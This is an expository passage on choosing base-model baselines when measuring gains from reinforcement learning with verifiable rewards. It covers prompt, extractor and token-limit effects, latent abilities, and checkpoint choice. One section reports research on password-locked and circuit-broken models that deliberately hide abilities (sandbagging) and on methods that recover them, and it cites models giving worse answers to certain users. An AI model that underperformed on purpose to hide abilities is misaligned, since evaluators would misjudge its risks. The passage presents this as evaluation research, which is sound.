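# Choosing the base-model baseline for judging reinforcement learning gains

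## What is compared when reinforcement learning is credited with a gain

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program or a person scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. To measure what the extra training achieved, they usually run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, before and after the training, and publish the difference in scores. That difference depends on both the training and how they ran the model beforehand, and some ways of running it make it look far weaker than others.

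Most careful measurements of this effect come from testing open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics. Results may differ for larger models and other kinds of task.

### A model that continues text

The "before" model is the base model, the checkpoint (saved set of weights) from which reinforcement learning starts. In the simplest case, it comes straight from pretraining and only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write a solution, or it may write another exam question, since textbooks list exercises one after another.

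In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often base models try to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. They gave six base models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with no text around the question, and had another model classify each response. DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 685 billion parameters, answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The paper's hypothesis is that their developers included concatenated question-answer pairs in the pretraining text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template.

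Even when a base model does answer, how it answers varies from one sample to the next. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, sampled 2,000 responses from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, to MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test drawn from MATH. Responses that opened with a full stop and a blank line were correct 71.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for those that opened with a full stop and a single line break. The weights and the prompt were the same in both cases. Some of the gap could arise because the blank-line opening was more common on easier problems, but on the 340 problems that drew both openings, the blank-line responses were still much more accurate.

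### Training on answers that a program can check

The reinforcement learning discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, takes the name from Lambert and colleagues and contrasts the method with learning from human preferences, because a task-specific checker scores each response and nobody has to build a model of what people like.

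1. The model receives a problem and samples several responses to it. In the runs by Wang and colleagues the number was 16.
2. A checking program extracts the final answer from each response and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. Developers sometimes add a reward for format, as *ReSyn* (2026) notes.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
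4. An update to the weights makes the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The next round samples from the updated model.

If all 16 responses are wrong, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a toy task that rewarded responses containing a particular line of film dialogue. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B's measured rate was zero both before and after training.

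In step 2, the model is rewarded under one prompt, one limit on response length and one way of finding the answer in the response. A response that runs past the limit usually earns nothing, however good its reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) uses this to explain why training under a tight limit first changes whether the model finishes. This matters for every comparison, because the RL-trained model has had thousands of rounds of practice under these particular conditions and the base model has had none.

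People who run these comparisons usually want to know whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or brings out abilities it already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts the literature into two camps and argues for the second. The first camp holds that RLVR only amplifies abilities from pretraining, since a solution the model never samples can't earn a reward. The second points to gains in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, as evidence of new lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues (2025) are the usual reference for the first view; in Yang's summary, their base models overtook the RL-trained ones on pass@k once k reached the hundreds. On the other side, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Clay and colleagues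 found that a model stuck near 10% on a single competition problem under right-or-wrong rewards exceeded 90% when the reward gave credit for intermediate steps. The baseline matters to this dispute because an ability is latent only relative to a stated method and budget for eliciting it.

### What a score contains besides the weights

Olmo-3-7B scored 42.2% on MATH-500 in the main evaluation by Wang and colleagues. Quite a lot stands behind that number:

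- The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with the answer on a last line after the word "Answer:". It contained no worked examples.
- For decoding, the rule for picking each next token, the evaluation drew at random among the more probable tokens at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperature sets how far the draw strays from the most probable choice.)
- Each response could run to 31,744 tokens.
- The answer extractor took the last "Answer:" line or, if there was none, an expression in a box. Another program checked whether the result was equivalent to the reference answer. A response from which the extractor got nothing counted as wrong.
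- The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the score is the average share of correct ones.

Changing any of these can change the score that the same weights receive. Liu and colleagues recorded 0.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a conversational template borrowed from DeepSeek-R1, and 69.0% with only the question as the prompt. The number of attempts also has a large effect. Olmo-3-7B scored 42.2% with a single attempt per problem, but with 16 attempts it solved an estimated 94.0% of the problems at least once.

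The token limit and the extractor are easier to overlook because they look like routine details. Yang selected problems on which RL-trained models had finished more often and scored higher than their base models under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the base models scored 0.44 and the RL-trained models 0.68. When the limit was raised to 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 0.80. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used two extractors to score the same stored outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained successor on 500 multiple-choice science questions. The measured gain from training was 30.6 points when the extractor accepted only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the text.

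Elicitation is the general word for whatever gets a model to show an ability. It covers the prompt and the sampling, and also stronger measures such as tools or a little training. It is convenient to count the token limit and the extractor as elicitation too, so that a score can be written as $S(\text{model}, e)$, where $e$ is everything besides the weights.

### Splitting a reported gain in two

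A study that credits reinforcement learning with a gain has measured $S(\text{RL}, e_1)$ for the RL-trained model and $S(\text{base}, e_0)$ for the base model. Sometimes $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the same and sometimes they are not. Let $e^*$ be the best elicitation of the base model that the rules of the comparison permit. Adding and subtracting $S(\text{base}, e^*)$ gives

$$\underbrace{S(\text{RL}, e_1) - S(\text{base}, e_0)}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{[S(\text{RL}, e_1) - S(\text{base}, e^*)]}_{\text{residual gain}} + \underbrace{[S(\text{base}, e^*) - S(\text{base}, e_0)]}_{\text{baseline shortfall}}$$

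The baseline shortfall is how much lower the base model scored because the study ran it badly. The residual gain is the reported gain minus this shortfall.

In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 40 when it gets only the question (zero-shot) and 55 when the prompt also contains a few worked examples (few-shot). The RL-trained model scores 62. A study that uses the zero-shot score as its baseline reports a gain of 22 points. If few-shot prompting is the best elicitation permitted, 15 of those points are baseline shortfall and 7 are residual gain.

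This identity holds whatever the numbers are, so the only difficulty is choosing $e^*$. Permitting more methods can only raise the true value of $S(\text{base}, e^*)$, which lowers the residual gain. The residual gain can be negative, but the shortfall can't be as long as $e_0$ is on the list of permitted methods. Someone who tries fifty prompts on the test problems and keeps the best score has partly selected for luck, so the search for $e^*$ should use other problems.

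Some studies report the split as a ratio. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) divides a method's improvement over the base model by the improvement from reinforcement learning. When the method is a better elicitation of the base model, this ratio is the shortfall divided by the reported gain, or 15/22 (68%) in the invented case. The ratio is unstable when the reported gain is small, so Lyu, who computes a similar fraction for answer format, adds up the gains over many comparisons before dividing.

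Wang and colleagues published enough scores to fill in the identity for a real pair of models, Olmo-3-7B and the RL-trained model that its developers released. For the stronger elicitation, they supplied only the first two tokens of every response (together a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay") and let the base model continue. They chose this opening using training problems, without looking at the answers. It is the better of two elicitations under one prompt, and a stronger one may well exist. The last three columns are differences calculated from their scores.

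| Test | Base, as prompted | Base, with fixed opening | RL-trained | Reported gain | Baseline shortfall | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | −2.9 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 35.3 | 28.6 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 15.4 | 40.8 | −25.4 |

On MATH-500, the shortfall accounts for the whole gain. On AIME 2024, which is harder, about half of the gain remains, although that test has only 30 problems, so 11.9 points is three or four problems. The remaining gain therefore depends on both the model and the test, and a single test doesn't show how much the training helps in general.

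GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is the odd row. The 25-point drop after training probably doesn't reflect a loss of skill at simple arithmetic, because with 16 attempts the RL-trained model solved 97.2% of these problems and the base model with the fixed opening solved 97.7%. More likely, the RL-trained model, too, scored below its ability.

### The same effort on both sides

Nothing in the identity improves the elicitation of the RL-trained model. Its score stays at $S(\text{RL}, e_1)$, and if $e_1$ suits it badly, the residual gain comes out too low. To compare each model at its best, one has to add the RL-trained model's own shortfall back in:

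$$S(\text{RL}, e^*_{\text{RL}}) - S(\text{base}, e^*) = \text{residual gain} + [S(\text{RL}, e^*_{\text{RL}}) - S(\text{RL}, e_1)]$$

The correction can be very large. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B by reinforcement learning with the "Answer:" prompt and also tested it with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer. With the boxed prompt, the base model scored 46.0% on MATH-500 and the RL-trained model 54.3%, a reported gain of 8.3 points. A short fixed opening raised the base model's score to 91.5%. If only the base model is given an opening, the residual gain is −37.2 points, which would suggest that training made the model much worse. But with a fixed opening of its own, the RL-trained model scored 92.4%, 0.9 points above the base model.

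With the "Answer:" prompt used in its training, the same RL-trained model scored 89.7%, and the fixed opening added only 0.1 percentage points. With the same prompt, the base model scored 69.8% without the opening and 85.2% with it.

Giving both models an identical prompt, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* does, therefore controls for less than it seems to, because the prompt still favours the model that was trained on it. In the Olmo-3-32B case, two prompts were each given to both models, and the reported gain was 8.3 points with one and 19.9 with the other. Equal effort means giving both models the same list of permitted methods and the same amount of searching, even if the search ends in a different prompt for each. The extractor, however, should be the same program for both models because it is part of the marking. Lyu applied the more lenient extractor to both models' outputs before calculating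 the 9.8-point difference.

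## Deciding how strongly the base model must be elicited

How strong the baseline has to be depends on the claim about the gain. A company choosing a model for a product may only want to know whether the RL-trained model does better when both models run in the ordinary way. A researcher who thinks reinforcement learning taught the model something new needs a much stronger baseline, because a different prompt might have brought out the same skill in the base model.

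### Baselines from weakest to strongest

The table lists the usual choices. Each row also permits everything in the rows above it.

| Baseline | What the base model may use | Claim that a remaining gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Default zero-shot | The question in the default format | More useful as shipped |
| Same prompt | The prompt from the RL-trained model's evaluation | More useful as shipped, for people who use that prompt |
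| Best simple prompt | A handful of hand-written instructions, compared on other problems | Better than free prompting |
| Few-shot | A few worked examples | Better than free prompting |
| Searched prompt or scaffold | Automatic prompt search, or a program around the model that adds tools, retries or several prompting steps | Not reachable without changing the weights, as far as the search went |
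| Many samples | $k$ responses to each problem | Not reachable without changing the weights, within $k$ samples |
| Brief training | A small weight update on a stated number of examples | Not reachable within budget $B$ |

The same scores can support one of these claims and undercut another. On MATH-500, the RL-trained Olmo-3-7B was more useful as shipped than its base model, but it didn't beat prompting alone, since a two-token opening put the base model slightly ahead.

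A base model that gets one response in 16 right is much less useful than a model that is right the first time, unless the user can pick out the correct response. A many-samples baseline therefore tests whether the base model can reach a solution at all, and is a poor measure of how convenient the model is to use.

Brief training is the only baseline in the table that changes the base model's weights. With enough examples, it could teach the base model the skill from scratch, so a study that uses this baseline has to state how many examples it used and where they came from.

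### What makes an ability latent

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the ability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French-English dictionary isn't.

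To use this idea for baselines, one has to state what counts as reasonable and how much effort is allowed. Let $E$ be a set of elicitations, $B$ a budget and $\tau$ a score on a stated set of problems. The ability to score $\tau$ is latent in the base model, relative to $E$ and $B$, if the default elicitation yields less than $\tau$ and

$$\exists\, e \in E:\quad \text{cost}(e) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad S(\text{base}, e) \ge \tau.$$

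The claim "the base model could already do this" is incomplete until someone specifies $E$, $B$, $\tau$ and the problems. Two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the claim because one permits 1,000 samples and the other permits one.

The budget covers one-time work, such as finding a good prompt or training on examples, and work repeated for every question, such as sampling 100 responses. A fair comparison should include both, and preferably also the hours people spent on elicitation.

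Under this definition, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A single $e$ that works shows that the ability is latent, but showing that it isn't latent requires ruling out every $e$ in $E$ that fits the budget. This is rarely possible with prompts because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, a prompt that nobody has found might still work.

Even with a fixed prompt, a base model may fail in every sample on a problem it can sometimes solve. If each response has a probability $p$ of being correct, then $n$ responses all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, 64 responses all fail 53% of the time. After 64 failures on one problem, we can only say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 4.6%. A reinforcement learning run that samples similar problems thousands of times could easily find successes that the baseline test missed.

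Successes can mislead too, if they come from guessing. On a question with four options, at least one of 16 random guesses will be correct 99% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes reading a random sample of the base model's successful responses to check whether the reasoning is valid, and reporting the share that reached the correct answer by accident.

### Where too little and too much elicitation lead

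When the base model is elicited very weakly, almost any gain from reinforcement learning looks like a new ability. In the extreme case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with a borrowed conversational template, and against that baseline even simple addition would be credited to reinforcement learning.

At the other extreme, nothing looks new. A language model gives a great many token sequences a probability above zero, however tiny, as Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out. If a correct solution has probability $p$, then

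$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. A solution that turns up once in five attempts needs four samples for a better-than-even chance of appearing. One that turns up once in 100,000 attempts needs about 69,000. With no limit on $k$, both solutions were "already there", although nobody would confuse the two models in practice.

Prompts can trivialise the question in the same way by carrying more and more of the answer. Qu proposes measuring this with what he calls a handoff curve. The experimenter takes a verified solution, gives the base model its first $t$ steps, and measures the probability $H(t)$ that the model finishes correctly. $H(0)$ is the ordinary score. The composition gap is

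$$G(t) = H(t) - H(0).$$

A large gap suggests that the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem by itself. Near the end of the solution, a high $H(t)$ may only mean that the model can copy a result.

Using the same prompt for every problem ensures that it can't contain the answer to any particular one. This rule allows the two-token opening for Olmo and excludes the first half of a worked solution. But it also allows the dictionary, which would be identical for every word. A further check would be to give the same prompt to a model known to lack the ability. If that model also does well, the ability probably comes from the prompt.

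### The same gap in safety evaluations

People who test models for dangerous abilities have struggled with this problem for longer than people who study reinforcement learning. They call it the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in the evaluation and what it could do with better elicitation. For a base model, this gap is the baseline shortfall. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a naturally occurring example from Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models could give better ones.

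Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put sizes on such gaps. Benchmarks use different scales, so they converted each improvement into training compute:

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$, and measure its score with the improved method.
2. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach that score without the method.
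3. The ratio $C'/C$ is the compute-equivalent gain.

Few-shot prompting gave more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and less on other benchmarks. Asking the model to think step by step gave more than 9 on many benchmarks. Training a second model to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions gave more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the running cost. The one-time cost of the methods reviewed was typically below 1% of the original training cost.

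These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, often as lower bounds, and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The models are also several generations old. Still, a study that withheld worked examples from one of those models could have weakened its baseline as much as cutting the model's training compute 26-fold.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers put protective measures in place while a model's measured ability is still below the level they consider hazardous, because later users may find better ways to run the model. Testers can also overestimate a model. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers guidance on estimating abilities when there may be an elicitation gap. It also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss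 some of its failures as spurious, meaning unrelated to its ability. A researcher could similarly overestimate a base model by forgiving every failure that looked like a formatting problem.

### Tests in which the ability was hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the true value of $S(\text{base}, e^*)$ for an ordinary base model, so it is hard to tell how close any method gets to it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden ability.

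The researchers took a capable model of about 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password is a ceiling against which to judge any method that doesn't use it. The tasks were writing code, solving MATH problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects.

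Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well on most tasks:

- Where the answer was a long text, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.
- MMLU took a few hundred examples. A likely reason is that a single letter carries much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.
- Explanations of code errors stayed well below the ceiling, even with many demonstrations. The password behaviour for that task came from a stronger training method than imitation.
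- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, left performance below the ceiling however many the researchers used.

Weak demonstrations have affected real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they argue that this weakens the conclusions one can draw. A baseline made by briefly training the base model has the same weakness if the training examples are poor.

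The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. In one version, called expert iteration, the model generated 640 solutions per round and was trained on the best 64. After repeated rounds, it recovered most of its hidden coding ability. Anyone who used the locked model's default score as the baseline would have reported a large gain, and might have concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to program, even though the researchers had given it that ability from the start.

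On MATH, the same procedure did much worse. The locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved these problems, so it produced few correct answers to reinforce. The locked model had the ability here too, so reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a skill that the base model has.

These experiments probably make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they usually are. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the good behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have left it more accessible than an ability learned incidentally during pretraining. They tested this on tiny models locked from the start of training, which needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The researchers also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to make them resist clever prompts.

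Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had designed for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some were only password-locked. Others had also undergone circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Hofstätter and colleagues expected this to make the ability harder to recover. The table gives accuracy without the password. Prefill means supplying the first words of the response, here a phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer. LoRA is fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

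| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the password-locked models, a few words of prefill recovered far more than fine-tuning did. On the circuit-broken base model, prefill and both kinds of fine-tuning were effective, but worked examples left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. No method did well on the circuit-broken instruct model, which was trained to follow instructions.

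Fine-tuning's poor results seem to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed only a handful of examples for most tasks. The type of question may partly explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for MMLU, which is also multiple-choice.

The ranking of methods also changed when Niyigaba and colleagues told models to answer incorrectly instead of changing their weights. For Mistral-24B on MMLU, five worked examples lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%, while fine-tuning all weights on four demonstrations raised it to 68.1%. For Qwen3-32B, worked examples reached 73.0%, while fine-tuning averaged 63.6%, with a spread of about 19 points across five runs.

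These percentages don't carry over to base models in mathematics studies, because their abilities aren't deliberately hidden. But there too, a method further down the list of baselines can do worse than one further up. A study that tries only few-shot prompting, or only a single fine-tuning run, hasn't found the strongest baseline at that level. It also needs to try the weaker methods and keep whichever method does best on separate problems.

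### Asking what the base model can reach

Two papers from 2026 argue that "does reinforcement learning create abilities?" is a badly posed question, and each proposes something more specific.

Li and Liu start from a common training objective, in which the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

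Here $p_0$ is the base model's probability distribution over responses $y$, $q$ is the new distribution, $R$ is the reward, and KL measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_0$. A larger $\beta$ makes moving more expensive. With the sign reversed, the expression has the same form as free energy in physics, which gives the account its name. Its solution is

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

So training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The solution gives the correct answer 12.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 95.7% at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula has only reweighted an answer that the base model already gave occasionally, although such a jump can look like a new ability that appeared suddenly. If $p_0(y)$ is zero, no reward can raise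 it.

Because exact zeros are rare, Li and Liu use the idea of accessible support: the behaviours that a model can produce in practice under finite sampling, search and training budgets. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation changes the set. They describe four situations:

- The base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training stabilises it.
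- The behaviour is rare but appears with more samples, and training makes it common.
- A correct solution requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling can't reliably get through. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress may help.
- The behaviour is out of reach of the base model, and something has to supply new information.

For rare behaviours, Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on samples that a checker has already selected. If the baseline is instead fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, reinforcement learning may win only because the reward selected good samples.

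The paper contains no experiments, and it presents accessible support as a diagnostic idea without a single way to measure it. The formula also describes the result of perfect optimisation. A real run can only reinforce responses it samples, so the base model's success rate under the training conditions may matter more than $\beta$.

Qu's proposal is easier to test. He suggests measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is how readily the base model produces complete correct solutions, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step in isolation, when the prompt supplies the intermediate state and says which operation to perform. If a problem has steps $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and the model performs step $j$ correctly with probability $q_j$, coverage is the smallest of these:

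$$\hat c = \min_j q_j.$$

When support and coverage are both high, Qu expects training to amplify what the model can already do, raising pass@1 more than pass@k at large $k$. When the model has the steps but rarely produces whole solutions, the main difficulty is combining them. When both support and coverage are low, the model may first need to learn some of the steps. High support with low coverage suggests a fault in the measurement, since the model may be solving the problem another way or have memorised the answer.

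Qu tried this on an artificial task with three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. Operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem asked for a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. He first trained versions of each model on different mixtures of single operations and sequences, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, on 150 problems with 64 samples per problem.

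| Model and earlier training | F / G in isolation | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F only | 100 / 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F, then 300 sequences | 97 / 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G | 100 / 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, then 100 sequences | 100 / 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, then 300 sequences | 100 / 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
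| Gemma-3-1B, F and G | 100 / 100 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

Qwen3-1.7B could perform both operations perfectly, but it never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve it. After 100 example sequences, it solved a few problems, and reinforcement learning could then use those successes to improve it.

Before reinforcement learning, the Gemma model failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. Reinforcement learning therefore may not have created the ability from nothing, as the test results alone suggest. Qu concludes that measured support depends on the problems and the sampling method. Chance might explain the zero on the test problems just as well. If 0.3% of problems are solvable at that budget, a random set of 150 will contain none of them about 64% of the time. Under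 either explanation, it makes sense to sample the base model on the training problems too, because that is where reinforcement learning finds its rewards.

The measure of individual steps was also fragile. The Qwen3-1.7B model that had practised F and then 300 sequences scored zero on G in isolation, yet it used G correctly inside some complete solutions. Anyone relying on the isolated test would have concluded that the model lacked the operation. Qu acknowledges that he hasn't shown that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does, and has no principled way to set the thresholds between his categories. The task is also far simpler than real mathematics, where a problem may have several valid solutions with different steps.

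The two accounts can label the same result differently. Li and Liu would call Gemma's gain a reweighting of rare behaviour, because the model had rare successes on the training problems. Under Qu's scheme, the gain is evidence of learning to compose, because the model knew the steps but almost never combined them. Both descriptions fit the measurements, which is a good reason to publish the success rates and budgets along with the label.

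### Which mistake costs more

A safety evaluator mostly worries about missing an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that underestimating a model's potential for harm could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. If the evaluator elicits too strongly, the usual result is some unnecessary caution. It also matters little whether fine-tuning revealed a dangerous skill or taught it, provided that a malicious user could do the same fine-tuning. The right $E$ therefore depends on who will have access to the model. The evaluator may need to consider only prompts, tools and repeated sampling if people can reach the model only through a company's interface, but has to consider fine-tuning too if the weights are public.

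Researchers who elicit the base model too weakly will credit reinforcement learning with abilities that came from pretraining. But they can also elicit it so strongly that they credit pretraining with something the prompt or extra examples supplied. For example, if they briefly train the base model on solutions written by a stronger model, its improvement may reflect new information. It would then be wrong to treat all of that improvement as ability the base model already had and subtract it from the reinforcement learning gain.

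For a scientific claim, it makes sense to report the gain against several baselines, give the budget for each, and separate baselines that change the weights from those that don't. The number of attempts made during reinforcement learning can serve as the sampling budget. Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration, for example, generated 32,000 solutions over 50 rounds. If the base model solves a type of problem within the training run's budget, the run had successes to reinforce; otherwise, the gain needs another explanation, such as practice on easier problems.

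## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the test problems

Developers call checkpoints "base" after very different amounts of training. Many now finish pretraining with mid-training, a late stage on selected data, which often includes question-answer pairs, worked solutions and reasoning traces (written-out thinking, usually from another model). Olmo-3-7B is called a base model even though its mid-training data contained such traces. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* lists part of a data mix that the Olmo 3 developers published, including 898 million tokens of conversational solutions to MATH-style problems and 241 million tokens of solutions written as programs. Training on this data prepares a model for MATH-500, even if the model never saw the test problems.

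Some studies use the label "base" even more loosely. In one results table in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the "Base" row for Llama gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Starting from that model is fine, but its gain is measured from a later stage of training than that of Qwen2.5-7B in the same table.

The claim that reinforcement learning "only elicits" an ability is incomplete unless it specifies the training stage from which reinforcement learning started. Suppose mid-training taught a skill through a few billion tokens of worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then made the model use it reliably. Reinforcement learning elicited a skill that its starting checkpoint already had, but that skill came from mid-training, not general pretraining. Testing whether reinforcement learning could have taught the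 skill without the worked solutions requires running it from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them.

### Starting from several points in pretraining

The Harvard researchers behind *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* made their own checkpoints. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved the weights along the way. From these checkpoints they ran three kinds of further training:

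- direct reinforcement learning;
- supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, one per problem;
- supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems.

In the main experiment, the training problems resembled GSM8K, a grade-school math test. Reinforcement learning used only the final answers, plus a small reward for format. The researchers gave the checkpoints from before reinforcement learning eight worked examples in the prompt, the number that had worked best for those checkpoints, and gave the trained models none. This baseline is reasonably strong, so the gains probably don't come from base models misunderstanding the task.

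Direct reinforcement learning on a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. From 10 billion tokens onwards, its pass@1 roughly matched that of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed solely because of the random seed, and the reported scores come from successful runs. In one failed run, pass@32 ended lower than it began.

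The pattern changed when supervised fine-tuning came first. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper calls a rise at large $k$ "expansion" and a rise at $k=1$ without a rise at large $k$ "sharpening". It hypothesizes that fine-tuning has already shown the model correct solutions to these problems, so reinforcement learning mostly refines what the model learned from them, whereas a model that has seen no solutions has to find its own and learns new ones in the process.

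The checkpoint's starting success rate probably matters too. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem once in 200 attempts, which gives it a pass@32 of 15% on that problem. If training raises the success rate to one in 20, pass@32 rises to 81%, even though the checkpoint could already produce every one of those solutions. An expansion at $k=32$ shows that solutions became much easier to sample, but it is weak evidence that the base model couldn't produce them. With more samples, the base model may still catch up, as base models often did in the work of Yue and colleagues.

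The choice of baseline also determines whether the model that went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning appears to have improved. Its pass@32 was lower than the fine-tuned checkpoint's but higher than the pretraining checkpoint's, because fine-tuning had raised it by far more than reinforcement learning lowered it. A study could truthfully report either result, so it should give the scores of both earlier checkpoints.

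On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than the full sequence. The researchers tried two remedies. Using a 4-billion-parameter model raised the starting scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical data to the small model's pretraining, including the MATH-style solutions mentioned above, made the gain much larger. The apparent gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the pretraining data, at least for models this small.

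### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, can make a baseline too strong. A base model that has memorized an answer is scored as if it had solved the problem, and reinforcement learning can't raise the score on a problem the model already gets right.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has memorised 40. It solves 20 of the other 60 before reinforcement learning and 35 after. Its score rises by 15 points on the whole test, from 60% to 75%, but by 25 points on the 60 problems it had not memorised, from 33% to 58%.

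The same memorised answers can also inflate a reported gain. If a poor prompt lets the base model recall only 10 of the 40, its baseline falls to 30% and the gain grows to 45 points, 30 of which come from answers the base model would have recalled with a better prompt.

### Showing the model part of a problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination with a partial-prompt probe, which needs no access to the training data:

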